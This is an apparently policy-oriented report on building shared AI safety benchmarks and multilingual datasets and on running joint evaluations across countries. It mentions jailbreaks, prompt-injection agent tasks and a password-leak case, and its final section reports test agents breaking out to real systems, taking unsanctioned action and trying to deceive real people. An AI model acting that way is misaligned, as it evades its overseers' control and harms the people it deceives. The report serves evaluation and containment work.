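A benchmark can avoid all these failures and still measure mainly how capable a model is. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) examined this problem in *Safetywashing*. They collected dozens of language models' scores on standard capability tests and condensed them into one capability score per model using principal component analysis, which finds the combination of scores that best accounts for the differences between models. This capability score accounted for about three-quarters of the variation. They then calculated how closely each safety benchmark's ranking of the models matched their ranking by capability score, where 100 per cent means the same order and 0 means no relation.

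The correlation with model capability was about 80 per cent for both TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, and ETHICS, which tests moral judgement. A developer could therefore expect better results on both simply by building a more capable model. Scores on some tests of social bias improved little or not at all with capability. On WMDP, which measures knowledge useful for making weapons, more capable models did worse from a safety point of view because they knew more.

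Those models are now old, so the exact correlations should be treated as historical. A later study, *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), suggests that better test design can separate the two qualities. The researchers first recorded a model's answer under neutral conditions, then pressured it to say something else, which let them score honesty separately from accuracy. Larger models were more accurate but no more honest.

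A safety benchmark whose scores correlate highly with general capability adds little to what partners could learn from an ordinary capability test, so it is a poor use of joint money. The benchmark can still measure real improvements in safety. If more capable models give fewer dangerous medical answers, patients are safer whatever the cause. Before adopting a safety benchmark, partners could run it on about twenty models whose general ability they know and check whether it ranks them in the same order.

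### Perplexity as a common yardstick

Some developers want to agree on a measure of capability itself. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that AI companies compare their models by perplexity and use it to inform shared safety standards. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). If it always gave the correct token a one-in-four chance, its perplexity would be 4, and with a one-in-two chance it would be 2. Developers track the logarithm of perplexity, called the pretraining loss, during pretraining, the first and largest stage of training on text. Lower values of both measures mean better predictions.

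OpenAI published its own loss figures to start the exchange. *OpenAI 公开大模型 “困惑度” 内部数据，呼吁以该指标建立 AI 行业安全发展红线* (杨, 2026), a report on the Chinese site DoNews, gives a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. Large advances in cybersecurity and mathematics came once the loss fell below 0.8, and at about 0.76 models began solving long-open mathematical problems. Pachocki suggests that companies set common limits using perplexity and other measures, and cross each one only after reaching a specific safety milestone, such as better tools for monitoring a model's reasoning. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, then called publicly for agreed limits with safeguards before each step.

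The measure is attractive partly because it needs no human graders. Lorica (2026) also observes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that it has remained informative while many benchmarks have become obsolete.

Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan, replied within a fortnight in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's loss curve and offered to work on shared measures, but listed three drawbacks of basing a limit on loss. The first is that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward a model for solving problems and behaving well. The table compares four OpenAI models, using figures from Lorica and from 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the reply. The scores come from Anthropic's internal measure of overall capability.

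| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Similar to o1 and o3 | 127 |
| o1 | Similar to GPT-4o | 142.5 |
| o3 | Similar to GPT-4o | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower than o3 | 137 |

A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 was the more capable model. Kaplan also objects that a company could change its training to make the loss look worse without making the model weaker. He expects companies under such a limit to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of models acting against people's intentions. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement-learning environments, and 凤凰网 reports that it has evidence linking faulty ones to some recent incidents.

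Ivanov quantified the first objection in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*. Among reasoning models that anyone can download, capability at a given perplexity rose 52 per cent as fast as the capability of the best of these models (95 per cent confidence interval 35 to 75 per cent). If the same holds for the leading companies' models, capping perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure whether it holds for them, particularly once a cap has given companies a reason to look for ways to improve capability without lowering perplexity.

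It is also difficult to compare models from different companies. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that scores depend on the training data and on the tokenizer, the software that cuts text into tokens. Suppose two models predict a 1,000-character passage equally well, each with a total loss of 300. If one tokenizer cuts the passage into 250 tokens and the other into 200, the average loss per token is 1.2 for the first model and 1.5 for the second. Dividing by characters instead gives 0.3 for both, which removes this distortion. The models would still need to predict the same text, and none of it could have been in their training data.

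Kaplan's objections are strong enough to rule out perplexity as the only measure for a limit. Pachocki's proposal already allows other measures, so they disagree mostly about how much weight to give perplexity. Kaplan would add a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Mowshowitz sees value in following the trend within one company's models even if nobody can compare companies yet, and that seems the best immediate use. Governments would have trouble checking the numbers themselves, because perplexity is measured on a model before reinforcement learning and the leading companies seldom let outsiders use that version. A safety institute with access could help by measuring each company's models on the same private text.

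### One benchmark or a rotating family

A single common benchmark is cheap to run and easy to explain. It also lets institutes pool their budgets, so ten institutes that might each afford to write 90 good questions could together write a set of 900. But any mistake in the benchmark affects everyone, and every developer knows which test to prepare its models for.

A rotating family keeps the purpose, the construct and the scoring rule fixed while the questions change. Partners with 1,000 questions might retire the oldest 250 each year and add 250 new ones, so none stays in use for more than four years. Each revision needs a clear version number, as the Network recommends for all evaluation code, because a score on the 2027 version is not directly comparable with one on the 2026 version. Running the same few models on both versions shows how much harder or easier the test has become.

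Item response theory, a statistical method, can connect the versions more formally by estimating question difficulty and model ability on one scale, even if no model has taken every test. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, an online explainer, describes how Epoch AI and Anthropic use it to combine many benchmarks into a single capability score. The method also shows when a benchmark has become too easy for current models, which would help partners decide which benchmarks to retire.

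Some testing needs are too local for any common set of tests to cover. NIST's draft TEVV-Athlon framework helps organisations design their own assessments instead of relying on one-size-fits-all tests (ANSI, *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework*, 2026). Institutes can combine the two approaches, with each running a small common core of tests and adding its own. A multilingual prompt set such as AILuminate could supply part of that core.

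It is harder to decide how early to standardise. Common rules adopted now would make this year's results comparable and spare new institutes from inventing their own methods. But NIST describes consistent practices for AI evaluation as only beginning to emerge, and a rule fixed too soon could commit ten countries to a weak method. Competition between tests also causes problems, because developers can choose which scores to publish and will naturally prefer the flattering ones. UK AISI notes that network members have not even agreed on how flexible a template for test reports should be.

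It makes sense to first standardise whatever is easy to change later. Reporting forms are easy to revise, so partners could agree this year on definitions, which settings to record and how to state uncertainty. Question sets are hard to replace once governments have written them into rules, so partners could run two or three rival sets side by side on the same models for a year before choosing. A regulator that needs a test sooner can name the current version in its rules and set a date for reviewing it.

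## Building safety datasets across languages and countries

A shared benchmark can only test a model in the languages its questions are written in. Most multilingual safety benchmarks cover between 10 and 20 of the world's more than 7,000 languages, according to *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers. Developers also rarely do safety training in languages other than English. An institute that wants to test a model in its own language will therefore often have to make or adapt a dataset, and it needs to know which parts of that work other countries can share.

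### Three shared datasets

AILuminate comes from MLCommons, a non-profit that makes AI benchmarks, and Singapore's AI Verify Foundation. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes version 1.0, which has 24,000 English prompts in 12 hazard categories. A French version followed in February 2025, announced at the Paris AI summit (MLCommons, 2025). The newest multilingual work is *Pluralis v0.1* (2026), which covers eight languages and pairs text with images. Six regional teams, including ones in India, Pakistan and Bangladesh, wrote prompts about their own laws, religions and customs.

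AnswerCarefully covers a single country, Japan, more closely. The National Institute of Informatics and its partners published 945 questions in April 2024 and extended the set to 1,800 that September. People wrote every question in Japanese, each with a reference answer (Suzuki, Katsumata and colleagues, 2025, *AnswerCarefully*). Version 2.2 adds English translations for teams in other countries that want to adapt the questions.

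Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) gathered its data through red teaming, in which people try to make a system misbehave. In November 2024, 54 experts from nine Asian countries spent half a day looking for biased answers from four models. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025) records 2,209 submissions, of which annotators accepted 1,335 as examples of bias. An online round with 308 participants added 1,887 more. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence took part, although China is outside the Network.

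| Dataset | Makers | Size | Languages | Version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AILuminate (text) | MLCommons, AI Verify Foundation | 24,000 prompts in English | English, French | 1.1 (February 2025) |
| Pluralis | MLCommons and six regional teams | More than 7,000 prompts by March 2026 | Eight | 0.1 (July 2026) |
| AnswerCarefully | National Institute of Informatics and partners | 1,800 questions with answers | Japanese, with English translations | 2.2 |
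| Singapore challenge | IMDA and partners in nine countries | 3,222 accepted examples | English and nine Asian languages | First round 2024; second round, on data leaks, January 2026 |

Tattle Civic Tech, an Indian organisation, wrote 1,000 Hindi prompts on hate and 1,000 on sex-related crimes for MLCommons, with help from social workers, psychologists and journalists. Researchers have made a Chinese version of Do-Not-Answer, the English dataset from which AnswerCarefully took its categories. Work on African languages is at an earlier stage. When AILuminate came out, Masakhane, a grassroots group of African language researchers, was still surveying which languages were ready for a benchmark, because many models and automatic graders handle African languages poorly.

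### From categories to labelled answers

Partners first have to agree on hazard categories, and existing datasets define them differently. AnswerCarefully's "assisting illegal activities" category corresponds to five categories in AILuminate. AnswerCarefully also has a category for people who treat a chatbot as a human, which AILuminate lacks. Narrow categories are safer because partners can merge them later, whereas splitting a broad one requires relabelling the data.

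Each category also needs a rule for what counts as a bad answer. In AILuminate, an answer that gives medical, legal or financial advice passes if it includes a disclaimer, and annotators do not check whether the advice is right. This lets people without medical training label answers consistently, but an answer that recommends a dangerous dose could pass. Institutes that want to measure medical harm would need a separate test with doctors as annotators.

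The next step is to write or collect prompts. MLCommons hired three suppliers to write prompts for two kinds of imagined user, one who asks for harmful help directly and one who knows a few ways to disguise the request. IMDA ran a competition and gave the most points for getting a biased answer with a single prompt, since single prompts are easier to turn into a benchmark. About 86 per cent of successful attempts took only one prompt. The scoring partly explains this, but it still means ordinary questions often produced biased answers.

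Partners then put the prompts to several models and label the answers. For AILuminate, three people rated each sampled answer and the majority decided its label. MLCommons used these labels to train automatic graders, which it keeps secret so that developers can't build them into their products. If three people each spend two minutes on every answer, labelling 1,000 answers per language by hand takes 100 hours of work for one language and 1,000 hours for ten.

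Partners have to decide what to hold back before they publish a dataset. MLCommons randomly divided its prompts into a practice set and an official set, each with 12,000 prompts. Anyone may reuse 1,200 of the practice prompts if they credit the source, and developers can request the rest. The official set stays confidential, and MLCommons has reserve prompts to rotate into it.

AnswerCarefully has 1,464 safety questions for training and 336 for testing. Suzuki and colleagues trained a Japanese model on general instructions, with and without the safety training questions. Without them, 44.5 per cent of its answers to the test questions were harmful. With them repeated 16 times in the training data, the figure fell to 15.3 per cent, and the model did no worse on a test of general usefulness. The training and test questions came from the same collection, so the improvement on unfamiliar harms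 may be smaller. Unlike a secret benchmark, the dataset still lets developers reduce harmful answers as well as measure them.

Clear version numbers matter even when the prompts stay the same. AILuminate grades most systems against a reference, the worse of the two best-scoring small models with openly available weights. If the reference gives bad answers to 2 per cent of prompts, a system that does the same gets "Good". If the reference later improves to 1 per cent, that system drops to "Fair" without having changed. Several leading models now get "Good" or "Very Good" in ordinary use, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), but every model tested did worse against jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around safeguards.

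### How much safety varies by language

The Singapore challenge suggests that safeguards are weaker in Asian languages than in English. Annotators accepted 67.2 per cent of the submissions in regional languages as biased, compared with 49.2 per cent of those in English. Participants submitted only answers they considered biased, so these figures do not show how often a model gives biased answers. Participants may also have been better at finding bias in their own language.

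The second challenge tested whether AI applications would reveal information they had instructions to protect. More than 80 experts from 14 countries attempted the same seven tasks in English and in a regional language. IMDA (2026) sorted the attempts into four types of attack. Three types succeeded more often in regional languages, with the largest gap being 53 per cent against 22 per cent in English. Attacks that relied on social or cultural framing succeeded more often in English, at 38 per cent against 26 per cent in regional languages. An approach that worked in Vietnamese did not produce comparable results in Malay, so partners can't assume that a test in one Asian language also covers neighbouring ones.

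The gap was smaller when the Network used parts of AILuminate and AnswerCarefully in its second joint test. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that safety in every language tested stayed within about 10 to 15 per cent of the English result, and that English did worse than some other languages on privacy. Safety in English is therefore a poor guide to safety in other languages, and the size and even the direction of the difference depend on the type of harm.

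### Translating or writing from scratch

Some of the measured difference between languages comes from bad translation. The translation company LILT re-checked versions of the GAIA benchmark in Arabic, German, Hindi, Korean and Portuguese. LILT's *Beyond Translation* (2026) attributes roughly 20 percentage points of the gaps between languages to translation faults. LILT has a commercial interest in this finding, and the figure may not carry over to safety tests because GAIA tests ability. But an error of even half that size would be as large as many of the differences the Network found.

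Translating existing prompts usually takes less work than writing new ones. If a native speaker needs 5 minutes to correct a machine-translated prompt and 20 minutes to write and check a new one, 1,000 prompts take about 83 hours to translate and 333 to write. The saving shrinks when the software translates poorly. The Canadian team that prepared the Network's Cantonese prompts had to correct them heavily because the software kept mixing in Mandarin. Translation also makes results easier to compare, since every country uses roughly the same prompts.

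Prompts written from scratch in the local language cover harms that translations of American prompts would miss. Suzuki and colleagues did not ask their writers for anything specific to Japan, yet 27 per cent of the questions contained some culture-specific content. One was a request for well-paid *yami-baito*, shady part-time jobs that can involve crime. MLCommons' *The Performance and Representation Gap* (2026) gives an example from Singapore, in which a user asks whether to give a Chinese colleague a clock as a retirement present. A good answer would warn that the Chinese phrase for giving a clock sounds like one for seeing someone off at a funeral.

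Two datasets show how countries could combine translated and native prompts. *KSAFE-MM* (2026), a Korean dataset of text and images, replaces the foreign references in an existing benchmark with Korean ones and adds new prompts about specifically Korean risks. AnswerCarefully labels each question to show whether it refers to Japan and, if so, whether another country could adapt it just by swapping the names. Partners could translate the questions that don't refer to Japan or that need only new names, and spend the money they save on native prompts. Given the Japanese figure, a quarter native content would be a reasonable start. Each country should report its scores on the translated and native parts separately.

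### How far annotators agree

A dataset is only as good as its labels, and the percentage of answers on which annotators agree can overstate how consistent their judgments are. If two annotators each accept 90 of the same 100 answers, they agree on at least 80, even if they never reject the same answer.

| | B accepts | B rejects |
|---|---|---|
| A accepts | 86 | 4 |
| A rejects | 4 | 6 |

They agree on 92 answers, which sounds excellent. But if each had accepted 90 per cent at random, they would both have accepted 81 per cent of the answers and both rejected 1 per cent, so chance alone gives 82 per cent agreement. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining room for agreement the annotators achieved:

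(0.92 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.56.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If each annotator had accepted only half of the answers, the same 92 per cent agreement would have given a kappa of 0.84. The lower figure matters for safety because, as the table shows, the annotators agreed on only 6 of the 14 answers that at least one of them rejected.

Real annotators have similar trouble. Suzuki and colleagues asked three people to rate answers on a five-point scale, and the correlation between any two people's ratings was between 0.67 and 0.70. When GPT-4 graded the answers, its ratings had a correlation of 0.51 with the human average. This rose to 0.67 when GPT-4 was given the reference answers, so reference answers are worth sharing along with the prompts. In Singapore, annotation was the hardest part of the project. Annotators struggled to choose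 between "harmful" and "not harmful", and some thought a sliding scale might have worked better.

### When annotators live under different laws

Annotators in different countries may disagree because someone was careless, but they may also both be right. One Cantonese prompt was about copying T.S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, and the annotators judged it under Canadian law. Vij and colleagues note that the poem's copyright expired in Canada in 2016. In Britain it lasts until the end of 2035, so an answer that is harmless in Canada could help someone break the law in Britain.

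When labels differ between countries, partners can find out why by having at least two people in each country label the same answers. If agreement (measured by kappa) is 0.8 within each country but 0.5 between them, the countries probably have different rules. If it is 0.5 everywhere, the instructions are probably unclear, and rewriting them will help more than negotiating.

Where the rules really differ, each country can keep its own set of labels for the shared answers. A model then gets separate Canadian and British scores, and neither country has to compromise. However, this multiplies the labelling work, gives buyers no single score, and makes national results hard for outsiders to judge. South Korea used its own tools for its first national safety evaluation, in which a model from the Korean company Kakao outscored models from Meta and Mistral, according to MLex's *South Korea conducts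 first AI-model safety evaluation in bid to develop expertise* (2025). Other governments would learn more from that result if they also ran some of the same tests.

A common core solves this problem by limiting the shared score to harms that all partners treat alike, such as the sexual exploitation of children. However, it leaves out disputed subjects, where users may most need protection. Partners can also publish every annotator's rating and country instead of a single verdict. This would preserve the British view of the Eliot prompt, which a majority vote among two Canadians and one Briton would erase. *Pluralis v0.1* partly avoids a single verdict by labelling safety and cultural appropriateness separately, so an answer can be safe but rude.

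The best arrangement is probably to base the headline score on a common core, use national labels for everything else, and keep the individual ratings for both. Storing ratings that have already been collected costs almost nothing and lets a country that joins later apply its own rules to them.

### Incident records

Records of real incidents are the other kind of safety data that countries can share. The AI Incident Database groups all the reports about one event under a single number. Each record has a date, a short description, links to the reports, and the names of the alleged developer, the organisation that used the system and those it harmed. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that uses software to find and classify incidents in the news. This takes less human work per event but makes misclassification more likely.

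In February 2025 the OECD also published a common reporting framework with 29 criteria, including the harm, the people affected and the AI system involved. Countries can build it into their own reporting systems and still exchange records. AILuminate uses the OECD's definitions of hazard, harm and risk, so the two kinds of safety data already share some vocabulary.

Because both collections rely on press reports, they can give a false picture of how countries compare. Suppose country A has 200 incidents a year and its newspapers cover one in ten, while country B has 1,000 and its newspapers cover one in a hundred. The database will contain 20 incidents from A and 10 from B, so A will look twice as dangerous although B had five times as many. Some kinds of harm may also be underreported, because journalists tend to prefer to cover deaths and famous companies over a bank's chatbot that gives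 thousands of customers bad advice, and victims of sexual deepfakes may not want publicity.

Institutes should therefore avoid using these records to compare countries or measure trends. The records are still useful for writing prompts, since a single well-documented scam in Swahili can justify ten prompts. Better counts would require confidential reports from companies, hospitals and regulators, which partners could exchange without the victims' names.

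### Speech rules, working conditions and misuse

Tests that use shared categories can apply one country's speech rules to other countries. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that AILuminate follows American cultural norms and that its makers held no public comment period. Its defamation rule permits damaging falsehoods about someone who died at least 25 years ago, a legal choice other countries might not make. AnswerCarefully's reference answers follow values from the G7's Hiroshima AI Process, including democracy, which some governments would not accept as a standard.

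Governments could also use a category such as bias to discourage criticism. In the Singapore challenge, one model agreed with a Thai user that rich people get away with crimes, and annotators labelled this as socio-economic bias, though many people would call it a political opinion. No wording will remove this problem, but partners can limit it by keeping disputed subjects out of the common core and publishing the rule behind each label. A country should be able to leave out a category without losing access to the rest, as AILuminate already allows for sexual content and specialised advice.

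Building safety datasets can harm the people who do it, because they have to read threats and descriptions of abuse. Projects that rely on volunteers may also get this labour free from people in the poorest countries. Automatic graders reduce the reading but can't replace it, especially in languages they handle badly. IMDA recommends planning for the cost, time and complexity of annotation from the start. A joint budget should cover proper wages and counselling, and allow for limits on daily exposure and the right to refuse a category of content. If the partners can't afford this for every language they planned to include, they should cover fewer languages.

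People could reuse published prompts to attack models. The danger is small for plain questions, such as a request for a stranger's home address, because anyone could think of them. It is greater for prompts that have already got past a safeguard, and greater still for the harmful answers. Partners can publish the plain questions with safe reference answers, send successful attacks privately to the developers, and release those attacks once they no longer work. If partners withheld everything, developers could not train on the data and outside researchers could not find its mistakes.

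## Running the same test in several countries

In a joint test, bodies from several countries test the same AI system under an agreed protocol and compare the results. The Network has published three. In the first, three institutes gave one model the same set of school maths problems, and their results differed by up to 6.5 percentage points. UK AISI's account of the Network's July 2026 meeting mentions no fourth test, though members plan more guidance, especially on testing agents.

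| | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B | Anonymous: two for fraud and data leaks, two for cybersecurity |
| Tests | GSM8K, SQuAD 2.0, MMMLU | Up to 699 prompts per language on five kinds of harm; two cybersecurity benchmarks | 156 tasks per language on fraud and data leaks; 119 cybersecurity tasks |
| Languages | 14, on MMMLU only | Ten | Nine, for fraud and data leaks |
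| Leaders | United States, United Kingdom, Singapore | Singapore and Japan (languages), United Kingdom (cybersecurity) | Singapore (fraud and data leaks), United Kingdom (cybersecurity) |

### What the three exercises found

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) chose easy, probably saturated benchmarks for its pilot because it wanted to learn how to test together. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, Singapore first scored the model at 89.9 per cent, Britain at 94.8 and the United States at 96.4. All three had shown the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. When they compared code and transcripts, they found that their software extracted the final answer in different ways and set different limits on answer length. After they fixed this, Singapore's score rose to 96.2.

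Each team wrote its own prompt for SQuAD 2.0, which tests whether a model can answer questions from a given passage and recognise when the passage doesn't contain the answer. Britain's prompt gave basic instructions and scored 73.3 out of 100, while Singapore's included four examples and scored 77.5. The American team asked the model for step-by-step reasoning, spent longer refining its prompt and scored 82.7. Only the Americans ran MMMLU, a general-knowledge exam in 14 languages. The model did much better in English than in Yoruba or Swahili, but the worked examples it was given were all in English, which may have widened the gap.

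For the February 2025 exercise, Singapore ran the prompts in all ten languages, and Japan and Australia repeated the Japanese and Mandarin tests on their own systems. Each member then had people mark the answers in the languages it knew. Vij and colleagues report that the markers found 85.1 per cent of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7 per cent of the other's. Both models were weakest against jailbreaks. In Japanese, Korean and Swahili, at least one model handled only about half of these attacks acceptably.

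Britain also tested Mistral Large on two cybersecurity benchmarks, making 800 attempts at the tasks in one and 130,000 in the other. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) gives no scores for this work, but reports that agreeing on prompts and using Inspect from the start made the results quicker to review than in the pilot.

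The July 2025 exercise tested agents. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes three kinds of task used in the work on fraud and data leaks. Some asked the agent to do something harmful, such as finding a fake passport. Others were harmless requests, but a file or web page the agent had to read contained a malicious instruction. The rest were harmless requests that an agent could easily carry out in an unsafe way, for example by sending private data to someone with the same name as the intended recipient. Averaged across the languages, the larger model passed 46 per cent of the tasks and the smaller one 23 per cent.

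These pass rates don't measure how often the agents behaved safely, because agents also failed harmless tasks when they refused them or couldn't use the tools. In English, about 30 per cent of harmless tasks ended in such technical failures. Partners who want to measure safety should report harmful actions, needless refusals and technical failures separately.

Britain, Australia and the European Union's AI Office ran the agents on the cybersecurity tasks, and Canada, Kenya and South Korea helped analyse the results. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) confirms the AI Office's part. The agents attempted each task in two benchmarks, Intercode and Cybench, ten times. The choice of benchmark affected success far more than any setting the teams varied. For example, one agent solved about two-thirds of the Intercode tasks and about a tenth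 of the Cybench tasks.

Two of the findings could save money. Raising the limit on each attempt from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens produced almost no extra successes. Uncertainty about the success rate stopped falling after about five attempts, so partners testing similar models could halve the number of attempts. More capable agents may make better use of a higher token limit, so partners should retest its effect with each new generation.

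### A procedure for joint tests

These exercises suggest six steps.

1. **Write down the set-up before anyone runs the test.** This covers the model's exact version and provider, its settings, the prompts, the tools, the limit on answer length, the software that extracts answers, and the grader. Partners may still choose to vary the prompts, as they did on SQuAD 2.0. The pilot teams also discussed registering the plan in advance and agreeing on how to report negative results.
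2. **Run a pilot in every laboratory.** Thirty prompts should be enough to reveal answers that stop mid-sentence, broken tools or scores far outside the expected range.
3. **Exchange code and transcripts.** Partners should do this even if their scores match, because two mistakes can cancel each other out.
4. **Run the full test more than once.** The February 2025 results came from a single run per language, after checks in a few languages. A model's answers can vary even at temperature zero, the setting meant to make them most predictable, partly because providers process requests in batches.
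5. **Have people check the automatic grading.** They should mark a random sample in each language without seeing the grader's verdicts or the model's name.
6. **Publish enough for others to repeat the run.** The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends keeping full logs of both the tested model and the grader, together with the settings and the exact version of the code. Some developers have a further reason to do this, because the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires evaluations to be reproducible.

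Using the same settings for every model may not make the test conditions equivalent. In the cybersecurity tests, one agent did worse as the temperature rose, while the other hardly changed. Seah and colleagues suggest that the second agent's other settings already limited how varied its answers could be. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* recommends a quick trial of each model on a few typical tasks, which would show which settings matter before the full run.

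One institute can run the whole test while another repeats part of it on separate equipment, as Japan and Australia did. This takes much less work than ten full runs and can still reveal a fault in the main set-up.

### How large a gap chance can explain

Suppose an institute puts 500 prompts to a model and finds 90 per cent of the answers acceptable. If the prompts are a random sample of all prompts of this kind, the 95 per cent margin of error is

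1.96 × √(0.90 × 0.10 ÷ 500) ≈ 0.026,

or about 2.6 percentage points either way. A second institute's result has a similar margin. To find the margin on the gap between them, multiply by the square root of 2, which gives about 3.7 points. Two independent runs with identical set-ups would differ by more than that only about one time in twenty. If the second institute reports 85 per cent, the partners should look for a difference in set-up before they draw conclusions about the model.

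The 3.7-point figure applies when each institute draws its own random prompts. In a joint test they normally share the prompts, so chance explains less of the gap. If the two runs differ in their verdicts on only 25 of the 500 prompts, chance would rarely produce a gap of more than 2 points, since 1.96 × √25 ÷ 500 ≈ 0.02. The partners can find the cause by reading those 25 pairs of transcripts, which should take a morning at most.

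GSM8K has 1,319 test questions. For two independent runs of that length, chance would explain a gap of about 1.9 points between Singapore's first score and the American one, but the actual gap was 6.5 points. It fell to 0.2 points after the repairs. Britain's score remained 1.6 points below the American one. That is about the most that chance would explain for independent runs, and probably more than it would explain for runs that share the same questions, so a small difference in set-up may have remained.

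Partners should also agree on what the "±" in a result means. The pilot's "94.8 ± 0.6" appears to give one standard error, and the 95 per cent margin is about twice as wide. Smaller tests have wider margins. With 156 agent tasks, a pass rate of 46 per cent has a 95 per cent margin of nearly 8 points, so a 5-point difference between French and Korean could be due to chance.

### Where automatic graders go wrong

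A grader that works in English may fail in another language without any obvious sign in the scores. In the February 2025 exercise, the automatic grader and the human annotators disagreed on 18.9 per cent of labels in Japanese, 15.0 per cent in Telugu and 6.7 per cent in Korean. They disagreed on no more than 5 per cent of labels in four of the ten languages.

Japan's annotators also compared verdicts on 400 answers from one model.

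| | People accepted | People rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Grader accepted | 319 | 40 |
| Grader rejected | 0 | 41 |

The grader agreed with people on 90 per cent of the answers but accepted almost half of those that people rejected. Used alone, it would have rated about 90 per cent of the answers acceptable, when people accepted about 80 per cent. If the same grader made fewer such mistakes in English, the model could look safer in Japanese than in English when it was not.

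All the errors in this table were among the answers the grader had accepted, so people could have concentrated on checking those. About one in nine of the accepted answers was wrong, so a random sample of 100 should have turned up about eleven mistakes. Partners can't assume that graders are always too lenient. In the agent exercise, graders were more lenient than people for most languages but stricter for Mandarin, so each language needs its own check.

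The grader's most common mistake was accepting answers that began with a warning and then gave harmful help. In Farsi, it often missed refusals unless they came at the start. In a French test, a model had to keep the password "Delta012" secret. It declined to reveal the password but added that it was not "Delta012", and the grader still counted the secret as safe. Partners can collect such cases and try them on a new grader before the full test.

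Agents were harder to grade than chatbots. UK AISI reports that one grader disagreed with people on about 23 per cent of the agents' runs and the other on about 28 per cent. The graders sometimes passed an agent that had started a harmful task and then paused to ask a question, which people counted as partial compliance. Using two graders helps find disputed cases, but both can make the same mistake.

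The human marks have weaknesses too. In February 2025, annotators could see the grader's verdict and which model had written the answer, which may have influenced them. The agent exercise kept the graders' verdicts separate from the main marking sheet. Korean reviewers disagreed with each other and sometimes changed their minds. One person marked all the Farsi answers, and another marked all the Telugu ones. Having a second annotator mark even a fifth of the answers would show how reliable the first annotator's marks are.

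Some scores were also based on answers in the wrong language. One model answered more than three-quarters of the Telugu prompts in English, so its Telugu score mostly measured the safety of English answers. Partners should use software to record the language of each answer and report a separate safety score for answers in the intended language.

### Translated tasks and different tools

Translating a prompt can change how harmful it sounds. One English prompt was a request to "forge" handwriting, but the Malay version used a word meaning "copy". A model that refused in English and helped in Malay might have applied the same standard to both requests.

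Agent tasks are harder to translate because the names and parameters in a task have to match those in its tools. Suppose an agent has to email "Maria", and the translator changes her name in the task but not in the simulated address book. The agent can't find her, and the test may record a failure that has nothing to do with safety. Seah and colleagues found mismatches like this in names and parameters. Participants translated about 1,200 tasks and 1,000 tools and could not fully test every translated function.

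They decided to follow normal programming practice in each language, translating tool names only where local programmers would. This is more realistic than translating everything, but the agents don't face quite the same test in each country. A good check is to have a person or a simple script complete every translated task with the tools provided before the agent tries it. If the task can't be completed, its result should not count.

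Tools can be faulty in English too. A simulated search tool for GitHub, a site where programmers share code, didn't accept a common search format that the agents expected from the real site. In the cybersecurity tests, one task called a file "encrypt.txt" when its name was "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. Software searching the Intercode transcripts found signs of problems with the test environment in 40 per cent of one agent's failed attempts and 13 per cent of the other's. A better agent might have found a way round some of these problems, but the published success rates are probably too low.

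Some differences in tools matter less. When the teams took away an agent's direct tool for running either Python programs or system commands, success fell only slightly, because the agents usually found another way to run the same code. However, they used far more tokens, so two laboratories with different tools might report similar scores but very different token use. Comparing tokens and tool calls as well as scores would reveal the difference.

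### Keeping agents inside the test

An agent that can run code and use a network can do real damage during a test. By August 2026, agents had reached real outside systems or people in several cybersecurity tests. In one of these, run by the British institute, agents took unsanctioned action and tried to deceive real people, according to Stratfor's *AI Agents Demonstrate Unsanctioned Deceptive Activity* (2026).

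In *AI に仕事を任せたら、勝手に会社の外へ出た*, a presentation on company controls, the Japanese lawyer 渡邉 (2026) compares three cases. In the first, agents broke through a technical barrier. In the second, the way out was already open and the model misjudged where it was. In the third, agents used a person's approval. 渡邉 concludes that telling an AI system to stay inside is different from making it technically unable to leave.

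Partners should block all outgoing connections by default and try to get past the block themselves before starting the agent. The agent should have only fake accounts and passwords that work nowhere else. Someone with the power to stop the run should watch it, and anyone who might receive a request for approval should know that it comes from a test. Each laboratory has to take these precautions on its own equipment, because software that is isolated in one country may have an open connection in another. If one partner can't do this, another can run the agents and share the transcripts.

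Isolating the test environment from the internet can distort the results if tasks need internet access. In the Intercode tests, automated analysis found internet failures in almost all of about 40 hard tasks and in very few easy ones. The analysis counted a task as hard if agents usually failed it, so some may have been hard only because agents couldn't access a file. Putting copies of the necessary files and websites inside the test environment solves this problem.

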